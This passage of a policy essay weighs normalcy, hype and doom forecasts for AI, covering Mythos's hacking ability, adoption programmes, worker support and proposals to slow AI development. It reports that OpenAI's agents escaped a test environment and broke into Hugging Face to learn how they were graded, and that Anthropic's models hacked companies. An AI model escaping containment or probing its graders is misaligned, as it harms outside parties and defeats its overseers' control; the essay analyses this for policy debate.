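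The precedent shows that publishing a powerful security tool needn't favour criminals. But attackers with the older tools still needed a lot of skill to turn a flaw into an attack, and a model that also supplies the skill could enable people who lack it to attack.

The reply also sets out three marks of an extraordinary intervention:

- It is precautionary, so it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated the harm.
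- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention can count as extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger its justification should be. An emergency order requiring a licence for every new model would have all three. Voluntary tests before release would have few of them, if any. Kapoor and Narayanan think such tests could help by giving defenders time to prepare.

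Some of their own proposals are slightly extraordinary by the same three marks. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, burdens sellers who have done nothing wrong, to prevent an attack that may never happen. I think they could accept this, since they describe a spectrum and the burden is small. But then their real disagreement with Thompson is about how much of a burden a restriction imposes and how well it works, neither of which the three marks measure.

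The third mark is about accountability, and it already applies to American policy. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #79* reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier AI but isn't releasing it publicly, so voters can't judge it.

The history of nuclear nonproliferation offers some support to each side. Nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force, and Kapoor and Narayanan think it was enforceable only because enriched uranium is so hard to obtain. They see no equivalent for AI. Advanced chips come closest, but the reply argues that chip export controls do little to keep dangerous capabilities from the public, because freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

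They also recall that the American government tried to restrict encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The courts and later governments undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking. This is a good warning about banning technologies with both good and bad uses, but encryption mainly protects its user, while a tool for finding flaws can be used to attack someone else.

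Kapoor and Narayanan's fairest demand is that supporters of extraordinary measures say how far they would go. Someone who wants to keep a capability scarce permanently would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to the best closed models, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. Thompson's position is easier to defend if he only wants governments to delay particular releases.

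### The restricted release of Mythos

The debate was partly about a real case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. Anthropic announced on April 7th 2026 that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) says the model could do this without expert guidance, so Anthropic gave the preview version only to a limited number of companies.

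This was a small experiment in nonproliferation, though no government ordered it, and access soon began to leak. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorised group had got into Mythos through a contractor. A week later, Resilient Cyber reported that the security company XBOW had found similar hacking ability in GPT-5.5, which anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could use.

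Open-weight models were catching up too. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) discusses an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model released about two months after the American models it was compared with. It was competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but not as good at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren concludes that governments should prepare for everyone to have a model like Mythos on their desk, and concentrate on securing their systems. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had just issued a similar warning.

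It isn't clear how much Mythos changed. The security firm VulnCheck could initially tie only one publicly catalogued flaw directly to Anthropic's programme for sharing the model, and another analyst traced Mozilla's 271 bug fixes to as few as three catalogue entries. One entry may cover many bugs, so these counts could be too low. Attackers were using AI by then. Resilient Cyber reported that Google's threat researchers had found attackers using a model to discover and exploit a previously unknown flaw, the first documented case.

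Restrictions can also hinder defenders. When AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that frustration over this led to an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Nvidia, which launched the alliance, has a commercial interest in openness because it sells chips to people who want to run their own models. But Narayanan and Kapoor had warned of a very similar case in 2025, when they wrote that defenders would suffer if developers made models useless for security work.

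The arguments so far favour resilience over restriction, but defences have to diffuse too. Blank (2026), in *Anthropic Mythos*, argues that better security at the top "does not trickle down", and that most smaller organisations will leave their systems unpatched for years. He thinks attackers are ahead for now and hopes that AI-driven defences will eventually restore a balance. *The dual use gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a similar concern that attackers' abilities will grow faster than defences can be distributed to everybody.

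A simple model shows how much a temporary restriction might help. Say an organisation fixes half of its remaining flaws every *h* months. After a head start of *t* months, the share of the original flaws still unfixed is 2^(−*t*/*h*). The values of *h* below are invented.

| Organisation | Time to fix half its flaws | Still open after 3 months | Still open after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large software company | 1 month | 13% | Under 0.1% |
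| Accounting firm | 6 months | 71% | 25% |
| Small hospital | 24 months | 92% | 71% |

Three months of restricted access would help the software company a great deal but the hospital hardly at all, and even a year wouldn't help the hospital much unless somebody made the repairs or paid for them. Kapoor and Narayanan want this kind of help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. In their reply on the Knight First Amendment Institute site, they call the AI companies' own efforts "important but insufficient", though they accept that restricting access might be useful in the short run.

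I think the Mythos case supports a short restriction followed by public spending. The restriction gives the makers of widely used software time to fix it before criminals can search it for flaws, and the spending is needed to get the fixes into places that would otherwise take years to adopt them. The case gives little support to a long restriction, since rivals seem to catch up in months. It also weakens any claim that slow diffusion makes AI safer overall, because hospitals that are slow to adopt new software are also slow to adopt the secure version.

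### When the laboratory's own agents cause the harm

The attack on Hugging Face raises a different problem because no criminal was behind it. Agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* reports that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing and hacked into companies.

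No customer had adopted these agents, so slow adoption did not protect anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running an agent with access to tools is already a form of deployment. That would preserve the claim that harm comes from deployment. But this kind of deployment can begin as soon as a laboratory has an agent to test, so people would not have decades to adapt.

The incidents also complicate their argument that unreliable systems will fail in low-stakes settings before anyone trusts them with important decisions. OpenAI discovered the behaviour before giving the agents important work, but by then the agents had already harmed an outside company.

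Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They report that AI safety researchers mostly saw an alignment crisis, while security professionals saw companies that had neglected basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the security professionals that OpenAI's protections were inadequate, and they think known methods would have prevented the attack. But they write that controlling AI agents is "not a solved problem" and will get harder as the agents become more capable.

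They want investment in better control methods, in turning existing methods into usable tools, and in getting companies to use them. They also want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. In their view, standards for how the companies govern themselves should be a key way to "pace the frontier", Amodei's phrase for keeping AI development from getting ahead of safety work.

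This is a change in emphasis from a year earlier, when the guide said that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. They remain cautiously optimistic, but their optimism now depends on future research. They are also keener on liability. Their original essay warned that it can be hard to establish who caused a harm, but that is much less of a problem in this case because OpenAI itself has said that its models carried out the attack.

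The new proposals still fit their framework, because a laboratory that runs agents is a user of AI as well as a developer, but they bring regulation much closer to the laboratory than phishing filters would. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, another response to the incidents, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition but acknowledges that software can do terrible damage without volition. It predicts that new risks will resemble old ones and need less sweeping measures than either side supposes.

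Ordinary firms will face a smaller version of the same problem. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, argues that every company should rethink how it secures AI agents. If OpenAI couldn't contain its own agents, an accounting office that lets an agent log in to clients' bank accounts shouldn't assume that the supplier has secured the agent.

### Does normalcy breed complacency?

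Morris worries that normalcy forecasts will make the public and policymakers think they have more time to prepare than they do. She cites research showing that people are bad at understanding exponential growth, and thinks comparing AI to electricity encourages them to expect gradual change. She considers Mythos a sudden jump in ability that required a national security response. People who expect decades of adjustment might put off learning new skills or pressing for new laws.

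Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "normal" doesn't mean mundane. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Mounk objected that a technology on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal. Narayanan answered that individuals, businesses and policymakers should all take AI seriously. The guide also argues that AI is a harder challenge for institutions because its effects are unpredictable and they will have to react quickly. It adds that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the title, but wouldn't have conveyed the contrast with superintelligence.

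A sympathetic writer in Prospect still finds the word misleading, because it implies that AI's behavior is as understandable as that of earlier technologies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are a good example of what worries him.

Morris is wrong if she means that Narayanan and Kapoor tell governments to relax, since their programme would require years of work from several departments. She could still be right about how people will use the phrase, because a minister who has read only the title can quote it as a reason to do nothing.

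Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action in the United States even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. They blame this on too many veto points and too much procedure in government. They say restricting AI companies is easier because the president can do it alone and the burden falls on the firms that create the risk.

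If they are right about the cause, more alarm might only produce the unilateral restrictions they oppose. But their forecast also makes it harder to win support for resilience. A legislator who faces an election in two years has little reason to spend money on hospital software when the experts she trusts expect AI to take decades to change the economy, even though they would also tell her that attackers won't wait that long.

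## Should governments try to speed up adoption?

Under a hype forecast, governments have little need to promote adoption, because AI that did most jobs better and more cheaply would spread without their help. Under a normalcy forecast, firms and public bodies have to retrain people, reorganise work and change rules before they gain much, and some may never do so. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to help AI spread. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan advises them to "promote diffusion, not innovation".

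Slow adoption alone isn't a reason for governments to intervene. If an accounting firm puts off using AI because the software makes too many mistakes, the firm is probably right, and a subsidy would pay it to do worse work. Governments have a better case where the obstacle is something no firm can remove, such as an unclear law, or where much of the benefit would go to people outside the firm.

### Jeffrey Ding on diffusion and national power

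Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that diffusion helps countries compete with each other. In a 2024 book, he claims that a country gains more by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, even if someone else invented it, than by dominating the newest industries. Many scholars of international relations think dominating those industries is how countries rise. Ding says spreading a technology requires "skill infrastructure", meaning education and training that produce many ordinary engineers who can apply it, as well as a few brilliant ones. British mechanics' institutes provided this training through evening lectures during the First Industrial Revolution, and universities later provided it for computers through computer science degrees.

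His most recent historical case is Japan, whose firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. But computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, which had a productivity boom in the 1990s.

*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a set of reviews with a reply from Ding. In it, David Kang objects that Japan was never likely to catch up with the United States because it had far fewer people. Ding answers that in the early 1990s Japan's GDP reached 71% of America's, and its GDP per person about 85%. Those two figures can't be on the same basis, because Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and half the people producing 85% as much each would give about 43% of American GDP. The 71% presumably reflects a very strong yen. So Kang seems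 to be right that Japan wasn't close to overtaking the United States in total output. But population doesn't explain why productivity grew faster in America. Ding's account of that still holds up, as does Kang's other suggestion that Japan failed to reform its economy.

Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI, because it has more people with the right skills across its economy. He complains that American policymakers are preoccupied with stopping inventions from leaking to China, and warns that turning away Chinese students would leave the United States with fewer engineers.

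Daniel Drezner, another reviewer, points out that the theory leaves out politics. If the gains take decades, today's elected politicians will have left office before they can take credit for them. Ding accepts that diffusion is hard to campaign for because its benefits are spread thinly over many people, while support for a single industry creates a small group of grateful beneficiaries. This may be why governments find it easier to announce data centres than adult education programmes.

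The theory also assumes that diffusion will have time to matter. If one country built strong AGI years before the others, it might gain a decisive lead before its businesses had widely adopted the technology. dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, worries that Narayanan and Kapoor's focus on domestic diffusion leads them to overlook international competition and espionage against AI laboratories.

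### How governments can remove barriers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that regulation can help technology spread. Their main example is ESIGN, the American electronic signatures act of 2000. Before it, a firm that closed a deal online ran the risk that a court would refuse to enforce a contract nobody had signed on paper. No single company could have removed that risk, however good its software was. Under the act, a court can't reject a signature or contract just because it is electronic, with exceptions such as wills.

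Drones are a similar case. Before 2016, an American business generally needed its own exemption from the Federal Aviation Administration to fly a small drone. The agency's new rules let people who had passed a written test fly drones commercially, within limits such as a maximum height. Narayanan and Kapoor credit the rules with a rapid rise in registered drones and certified pilots. That rise is weaker evidence than it sounds, because drones were also getting cheaper, and requiring pilots to get a certificate would itself increase the number of certified pilots. But the industry probably could not have grown much while each firm needed its own exemption.

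The equivalent for the accounting office would be a clear rule on who pays when AI makes a mistake on a client's tax return. Even a strict rule might speed up adoption, since insurers can price a known liability more easily than an unknown one.

Badly drawn rules can slow adoption. A law might label all of insurance "high-risk", although reading a scanned form is much less dangerous than deciding a claim. Or it might treat a system as fully automated unless a human is involved in every decision. A firm with a good way to check a sample of decisions would then face the same paperwork as a firm that checked nothing, so it would have less reason to check.

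Other tools supply what Narayanan and Kapoor call complements of automation, things that become more valuable as machines do more. One is training, because a firm that pays to train a bookkeeper loses its money if she moves to a competitor, so firms train fewer people than the economy needs. Another is open data. If a tax authority publishes its rulings only as scanned pages, every developer has to clean them up separately, and small developers may not try. Once it publishes them in a usable form, everyone can use them at almost no extra cost.

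A better electricity grid helps less directly, because a power shortage at a data centre affects customers only through the price of AI. A lower price would help the firms in McKinsey's survey that had held back because of running costs, but it would do little for a firm that doesn't know what to do with AI.

Governments can use public procurement, their own purchasing, to give developers a reason to build products for schools, courts or tax offices before an established market exists. The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) adds a cheaper measure, a shared toolbox of open-source software that any public administration can reuse. With it, a small town would not have to commission its own system or find out for itself which ones work.

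Safety nets remove a different barrier. A clerk who expects to lose her income if AI succeeds has every reason to resist it, and her union and her representative in parliament may resist it too. Narayanan and Kapoor think stronger safety nets would reduce public anxiety, and they suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, which AI has already harmed. (Sharing out the wealth from far more powerful AI would be a much larger undertaking.)

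Retraining is harder to get right because it requires predicting which jobs will disappear. Narayanan's slides quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections now show radiology growing for decades. A government that had taken his advice would have closed training places and caused a shortage of doctors.

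### What governments had done by late 2026

All four of the large programmes below say they want more people and organisations to use AI, but they go about it very differently.

| Programme | Target | Public money | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | AI training for 10 million workers by 2030 | £2 billion in the 2025 spending review | Several "growth zones" for data centres |
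| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No adoption rate | No budget of its own | AI companies offered federal agencies chatbots for $1 for a year |
| China's "AI Plus", August 2025 | Over 70% penetration of smart devices and agents by 2027, over 90% by 2030 | No overall figure | Follow-up plans for manufacturing and education |
| EU Apply AI Strategy, October 2025 | Progress measures still to be developed | About €1 billion from existing programmes | Dozens of funding calls |

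The American plan, which the White House published, states most directly that slow adoption is a bottleneck, especially in large established organisations. It proposes places where firms can test AI under relaxed rules, and asks the Treasury to clarify that employers can often provide AI training as a tax-free benefit. It also calls for every federal employee whose work could benefit from an advanced language model to have access to one. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar, which removed price as an obstacle for a year. Agencies still had to work out what the chatbots were good for, and the suppliers presumably expect to charge more once people depend on their products.

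Matt Clifford, a technology investor, wrote the British plan, and the government accepted all 50 of his recommendations. They include opening up public datasets and increasing the computing power available to researchers at least twentyfold by 2030. For public services, the plan recommends a sequence called "Scan, Pilot, Scale", in which officials look for promising uses, test them on a small scale and expand the ones that work. This sequence fits a slow-diffusion view well because it assumes that nobody knows in advance which uses will succeed.

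China has set the most ambitious numerical targets. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (China's State Council, 2025) calls for AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. This "AI Plus" policy looks much more like Ding's own advice than the obsession with leading industries that Drezner, summarising Ding's book, attributes to China. It calls on every industry to improve its workers' AI skills, promises government funding and procurement, and instructs officials to tolerate some failed experiments. Under a later plan for factories, translated in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, the government will select 1,000 benchmark enterprises and aim to have three to five general-purpose models in deep use across manufacturing. China's Ministry of Education released its *“AI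 + Education” Action Plan* in April 2026.

The document doesn't define penetration, so it is hard to tell what the 70% target would mean for anyone's work. If a phone counts because it comes with an AI assistant, the rate will rise as people replace their phones, even if they never use the assistant.

The European strategy starts from a survey in which only 13.5% of firms used AI. It urges organisations to adopt an "AI first policy", which means considering AI whenever they have a problem to solve, while weighing the risks. More than 250 local Digital Innovation Hubs have become "Experience Centres for AI", which help small firms choose and try out tools.

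A billion euros is a small sum for the whole EU. Divided among Europe's 2.2 million manufacturers alone, it would come to about €450 each. The strategy's aims can also conflict. The European Commission says small firms need impartial advice, but it wants the hubs that advise them to promote European products. A hub couldn't do both for an accounting firm in Lyon that would do better with an American product.

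The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* reports that the funding calls are worth up to €1 billion and that an academy for AI skills is still being developed. techUK, a British trade association, lists later dates for other parts, with AI agents for manufacturing due in the last quarter of 2026 and AI screening centres for hospitals in the second quarter of 2027.

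The table shows no progress that a patient or taxpayer would notice. Adoption has risen, but it is hard to attribute the rise to the programmes. The share of European firms using AI reached 20% in 2025, according to Eurostat, but firms had answered most of that survey before the strategy came out. American firms' use of AI grew in 2026 without a national target, and it had been growing before the Action Plan. To find out whether a programme works, a government would have to introduce it in some regions or industries before others and compare them.

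### New York's chatbot and the cost of waiting

In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners with the city's rules. Reporters at The Markup tested it the following March and found that it described illegal practices as legal, such as employers taking a share of their workers' tips and shops refusing cash. The mayor, Eric Adams, acknowledged the errors but kept the chatbot online.

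The city's errors were worse than the same mistakes, which a private company's chatbot might also have made, because people have good reason to trust a government's account of its own rules. A café owner who followed the advice could have owed her staff money, and telling a court that the city's website had misled her might not have helped. Narayanan and Kapoor think the chatbot was badly tested, and that governments lose trust and legitimacy when they adopt AI this hastily. They also think many uses of AI by the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led in 2025, were dubious.

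The city could have avoided much of this at little expense. Its lawyers could have written a few hundred questions with known answers, tried them on the chatbot and published the score. Officials could also have limited the chatbot to finding and quoting the relevant page of the rules. Its answers would have been less impressive but much easier to check.

Governments can also do harm by waiting. Tax and welfare rules are so complicated that people already ask commercial chatbots about them. If the tax authority offers nothing better, a private company in effect takes over explaining the law, and the authority can't see or correct the company's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that governments will end up outsourcing basic functions this way, with less accountability. They cite the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, who thinks American agencies have a "procedure fetish". He argues that agencies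 add procedures to appear legitimate, but then perform so badly that they lose legitimacy.

The best pace therefore depends more on the task than on the agency. A tax office could let AI sort its post now, since a clerk can easily redirect a letter that goes to the wrong desk. It should be much slower to let AI reject a refund claim, because the person who loses the money may not know that she can appeal. A single adoption target for the whole office would not distinguish between these tasks.

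### Do adoption targets reward use or results?

Victor Seow, a historian of technology who also reviewed Ding's book, asks, "What counts as successful uptake, and according to whose metrics?" The choice of metric affects what people do, since an organisation that has to report how many employees use AI can raise that number without improving anything else.

Say two accounting offices each have twenty staff. In the first, everybody uses AI once a week to tidy up an email, which saves each of them ten minutes. In the second, four people use it to match receipts to ledgers, which saves each of them five hours.

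| | Staff using AI | Hours saved per week |
|---|---|---|
| First office | 100% | 3.3 |
| Second office | 20% | 20 |

If one office has five times as many AI users as another but saves only a sixth as much work, a grant paid per user would go mostly to the office that saves less.

Asking people how much time they save is an improvement, but it can still mislead. In late 2024 the British government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6% of their working time. Nobody knows what they did with that time. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own Copilot trial and found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. It hadn't designed the evaluation mainly to measure productivity, so the result doesn't rule out a gain.

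There is one good argument for targets for use. If firms have to experiment to learn how to organise work around AI, other firms also learn something from each experiment, even if it fails. The firm that pays for the experiment gets only part of that benefit, so firms will probably experiment too little on their own. A government could reasonably pay some firms to try AI before it is profitable for them.

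However, that argument supports paying for what firms learn, which a count of users doesn't measure. A better grant would require the accounting office to record and publish its error rate and the hours it spent on each return, before and after it adopted AI. An office that tried AI for a year and gave it up because checking the output took longer than doing the work without it would have earned the grant. Under an adoption target, that office would count as a failure, and its manager would be tempted to keep paying for the software.

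Two of the programmes leave room for this approach. The American plan calls for measuring how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks in fields such as health care and farming. The European strategy sets up an AI Observatory to develop its measures of progress, so the Commission can still choose to count correct diagnoses and faster permits instead of the share of organisations that have bought AI. But as evidence of progress in government, the strategy itself cites a survey in which 52% of public managers said their administration had already introduced at least one AI system. That figure doesn't show whether the systems work well.

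## What do hype, doom and denial forecasts ask governments to prepare for?

Public programmes to promote AI assume that it is useful and that organisations are slow to adopt it. People who believe hype, doom or denial forecasts don't share those assumptions, and they ask governments for very different things.

### Hype: data centres, light rules and shared wealth

A hype forecast assumes that AI will do most work at least as well as people within a few years, and that firms will use it almost as soon as it can do the work. If so, electricity and computing power will run short long before demand for AI does. In January 2025 OpenAI and three partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years, with the Trump administration's support. Europe's response was worth over €200 billion, about three quarters of it private money, according to CFG's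 *Beyond the AI Hype*. In April 2026 Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* reported that OpenAI had also called for faster development of the electricity grid.

If demand arrives ten years later than the builders expect, most of today's chips will be obsolete by then. A power line holds its value better, because it can serve homes and factories if the data centre closes. Governments therefore risk less by speeding up grid construction than by subsidising chips, as long as households don't pay for lines that only a data centre needs. OpenAI agrees that data centres should pay their own energy costs, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Backs 32-Hour Workweeks and Portable Benefits in New Policy Paper* (2026).

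Supporters of fast construction usually want light regulation too. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI, and the technology industry wants a standard that overrides state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes an estimate by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that overriding those laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate assumes that state laws are a major reason firms don't use AI. But most American firms without AI say it doesn't apply to what they do, and overriding state laws wouldn't change that.

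Hype forecasters also have to explain how people without jobs would share in the abundance. In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI warns that "incremental policy updates won't be enough". According to The Decoder, its proposals include a public wealth fund that would share the gains from AI among citizens, a tax on what companies earn from AI, and a higher capital gains tax for people with the largest incomes. OpenAI also suggests trials of a four-day week at full pay. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) also mentions safety nets that expand automatically and plans for containing rogue AI.

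Whether a country can afford this depends heavily on the growth forecast. A basic income of $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of today's GDP. If GDP grew by 76%, the ten-year gain in the earlier hype example, the same payments would take about 6% of GDP. If Acemoglu's forecast is right, they would still take about a tenth.

Governments tax wages heavily, so if income moves from workers to the owners of AI, tax receipts could fall behind the need for support even while the economy grows. OpenAI's proposed taxes on capital would help with this problem, whatever the company's motives. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) considers how several combinations of faster growth, inequality, job loss and a larger share of income for capital would affect federal debt.

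Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that ties most support for workers to the unemployment rate, so that the most expensive measures would start only if AI put many people out of work. The highest level in the table comes from Gizmodo, which also lists the measures Anthropic is studying for that level.

| Unemployment | Main measures | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, insurance against lower wages, tax credits for firms that keep staff and move them into different roles | The accounts grow slowly, and the credits can prop up unproductive firms |
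| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, rules to slow the loss of jobs | Many states' benefit systems buckled during the pandemic |
| About 25% | No firm recommendation; basic income, wealth funds and levies on AI use are possibilities | Some earlier measures could do harm by keeping income tied to employment |

Little is lost if the forecast is wrong, since longer unemployment benefits would help in any recession. But serious harm can occur without showing up in the unemployment rate. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, for example, fell while the national unemployment rate stayed under 5%. Anthropic recommends that governments also watch wages and labour-force participation, although neither would necessarily show a problem confined to one age group.

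Anthropic accepts that the investment accounts can't make up for permanent job losses that happen soon. At a return of 6% a year above inflation, $1,000 grows to only about $1,340 in five years, by which time some hype forecasters expect most office jobs to have disappeared. After eighteen years it grows to about $2,850. The accounts suit a forecast in which AI eventually replaces most workers but takes decades to do it.

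Shares in AI companies might work better as insurance, because they should gain most if AI replaces workers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that the existing federal accounts can hold only index funds, and proposes to change this. If AI disappoints, the shares will do poorly, but most people will still have their wages. The insurance would fail if an AI bubble burst and caused a recession, because people would lose their jobs and their savings together. The proposal would also benefit Anthropic if AI companies sold the shares to the government rather than giving them away.

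Critics doubt that the companies mean what they say. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, points out that OpenAI published its ideas while facing tougher competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that other critics considered the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". An interested party can still have good ideas, and a better test of OpenAI's sincerity is whether it supports a specific bill that would tax it. One possibility is Senator Mark Warner's proposed fund for retraining workers, which would draw its revenue from the depreciation of AI data centres.

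### Doom: licences, slower development or a halt

Doom forecasters expect AI to be just as capable as hype forecasters do, but the policies they propose don't depend on how fast customers adopt it. A model could cause a catastrophe while only its developer and a few criminals are using it, so they want governments to act before a model is released, and in some cases before it is trained.

The mildest version resembles aircraft licensing. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei had previously favoured transparency because he thought rules written too early would miss the real dangers.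 He changed his mind after Mythos showed what a powerful model could do to computer security.

In the same essay, he asks the government to speed up almost everything that people do with AI. He says a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through regulation, and he wants regulators to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests and trial participants. Strict rules for a model are compatible with faster approval for the medicines it helps to design. Little would be lost if he is wrong about AI, because regulators would only have to set the standard, and a method that didn't work would fail to meet it.

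By September he wanted AI development itself to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's computing power and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan, whose name also belongs to an open letter, has three parts:

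- Outside evaluators would work inside each leading AI company with the same access as employees, much as some bank supervisors do.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, with ways to check compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first part immediately. The second needs government help, because competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China so that the United States keeps its lead during a slowdown.

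He thinks a call to slow down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Now, he argues, even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If a dangerous capability is *T* years away at the current speed and developers want *d* extra years, they have to work at *T*/(*T* + *d*) of that speed.

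| Time to the dangerous capability at current speed | Speed that gains one year | Speed that gains two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 33% | 20% |
| 1 year | 50% | 33% |
| 5 years | 83% | 71% |

On Amodei's dates, gaining one extra year would mean cutting the speed of progress by at least half. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, so halving the speed would only return the company to roughly its 2025 pace. Amodei may well be right that progress would still seem fast.

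Sam Altman and Elon Musk both endorsed the essay, but Musk seems to have had something weaker in mind. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding them back wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents that OpenAI was still testing. The companies also had commercial reasons to keep going. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Anthropic had filed a confidential draft for a share offering and that xAI had raised $20 billion to expand.

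Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The third part of the plan can't start without both governments.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines legislation that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. People with more pessimistic forecasts think his proposals fall far short. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls even the safety standard that Anthropic hopes to spread "woefully inadequate" and argues that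 the company encourages others to race towards superintelligence by doing so itself.

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. In 2025 it proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. Members would monitor one another by tracking AI chips and how their owners use them. Narayanan and Kapoor object that governments couldn't enforce nonproliferation for long. Their objection is strongest against a plan like this, because the halt would have to last until somebody knew how to build superintelligence safely.

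Some American legislators want a national version. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The act would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until the government set up an agency to protect the public. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to accelerate AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when someone tries to shut it down. Current systems have already done the first two to some extent. The ban could therefore apply to AI well short of outperforming the smartest humans, depending on how an agency or court interpreted the rest of the definition.

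If the doom forecast is wrong, the harm from acting on it depends on which measure a government chose. Mandatory tests would cost developers some money and delay them by a few weeks or months. A one-year slowdown would delay new medicines and other benefits, but if the normalcy forecast is right, most firms would lose little, because they are still learning to use the models they have. A decades-long halt could lead to an enormous number of deaths that better medicine would have prevented. Any of these measures could also protect the largest companies from competition if small developers couldn't afford to comply.

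Morris worries that talk of doom could turn people against safe uses of AI in medicine and computer security. There is less support for the complaint that such talk distracts the public from harms AI is already causing. She cites research in which stories about extinction made people more afraid of extinction but no less concerned about other risks.

### Denial: proof before purchase

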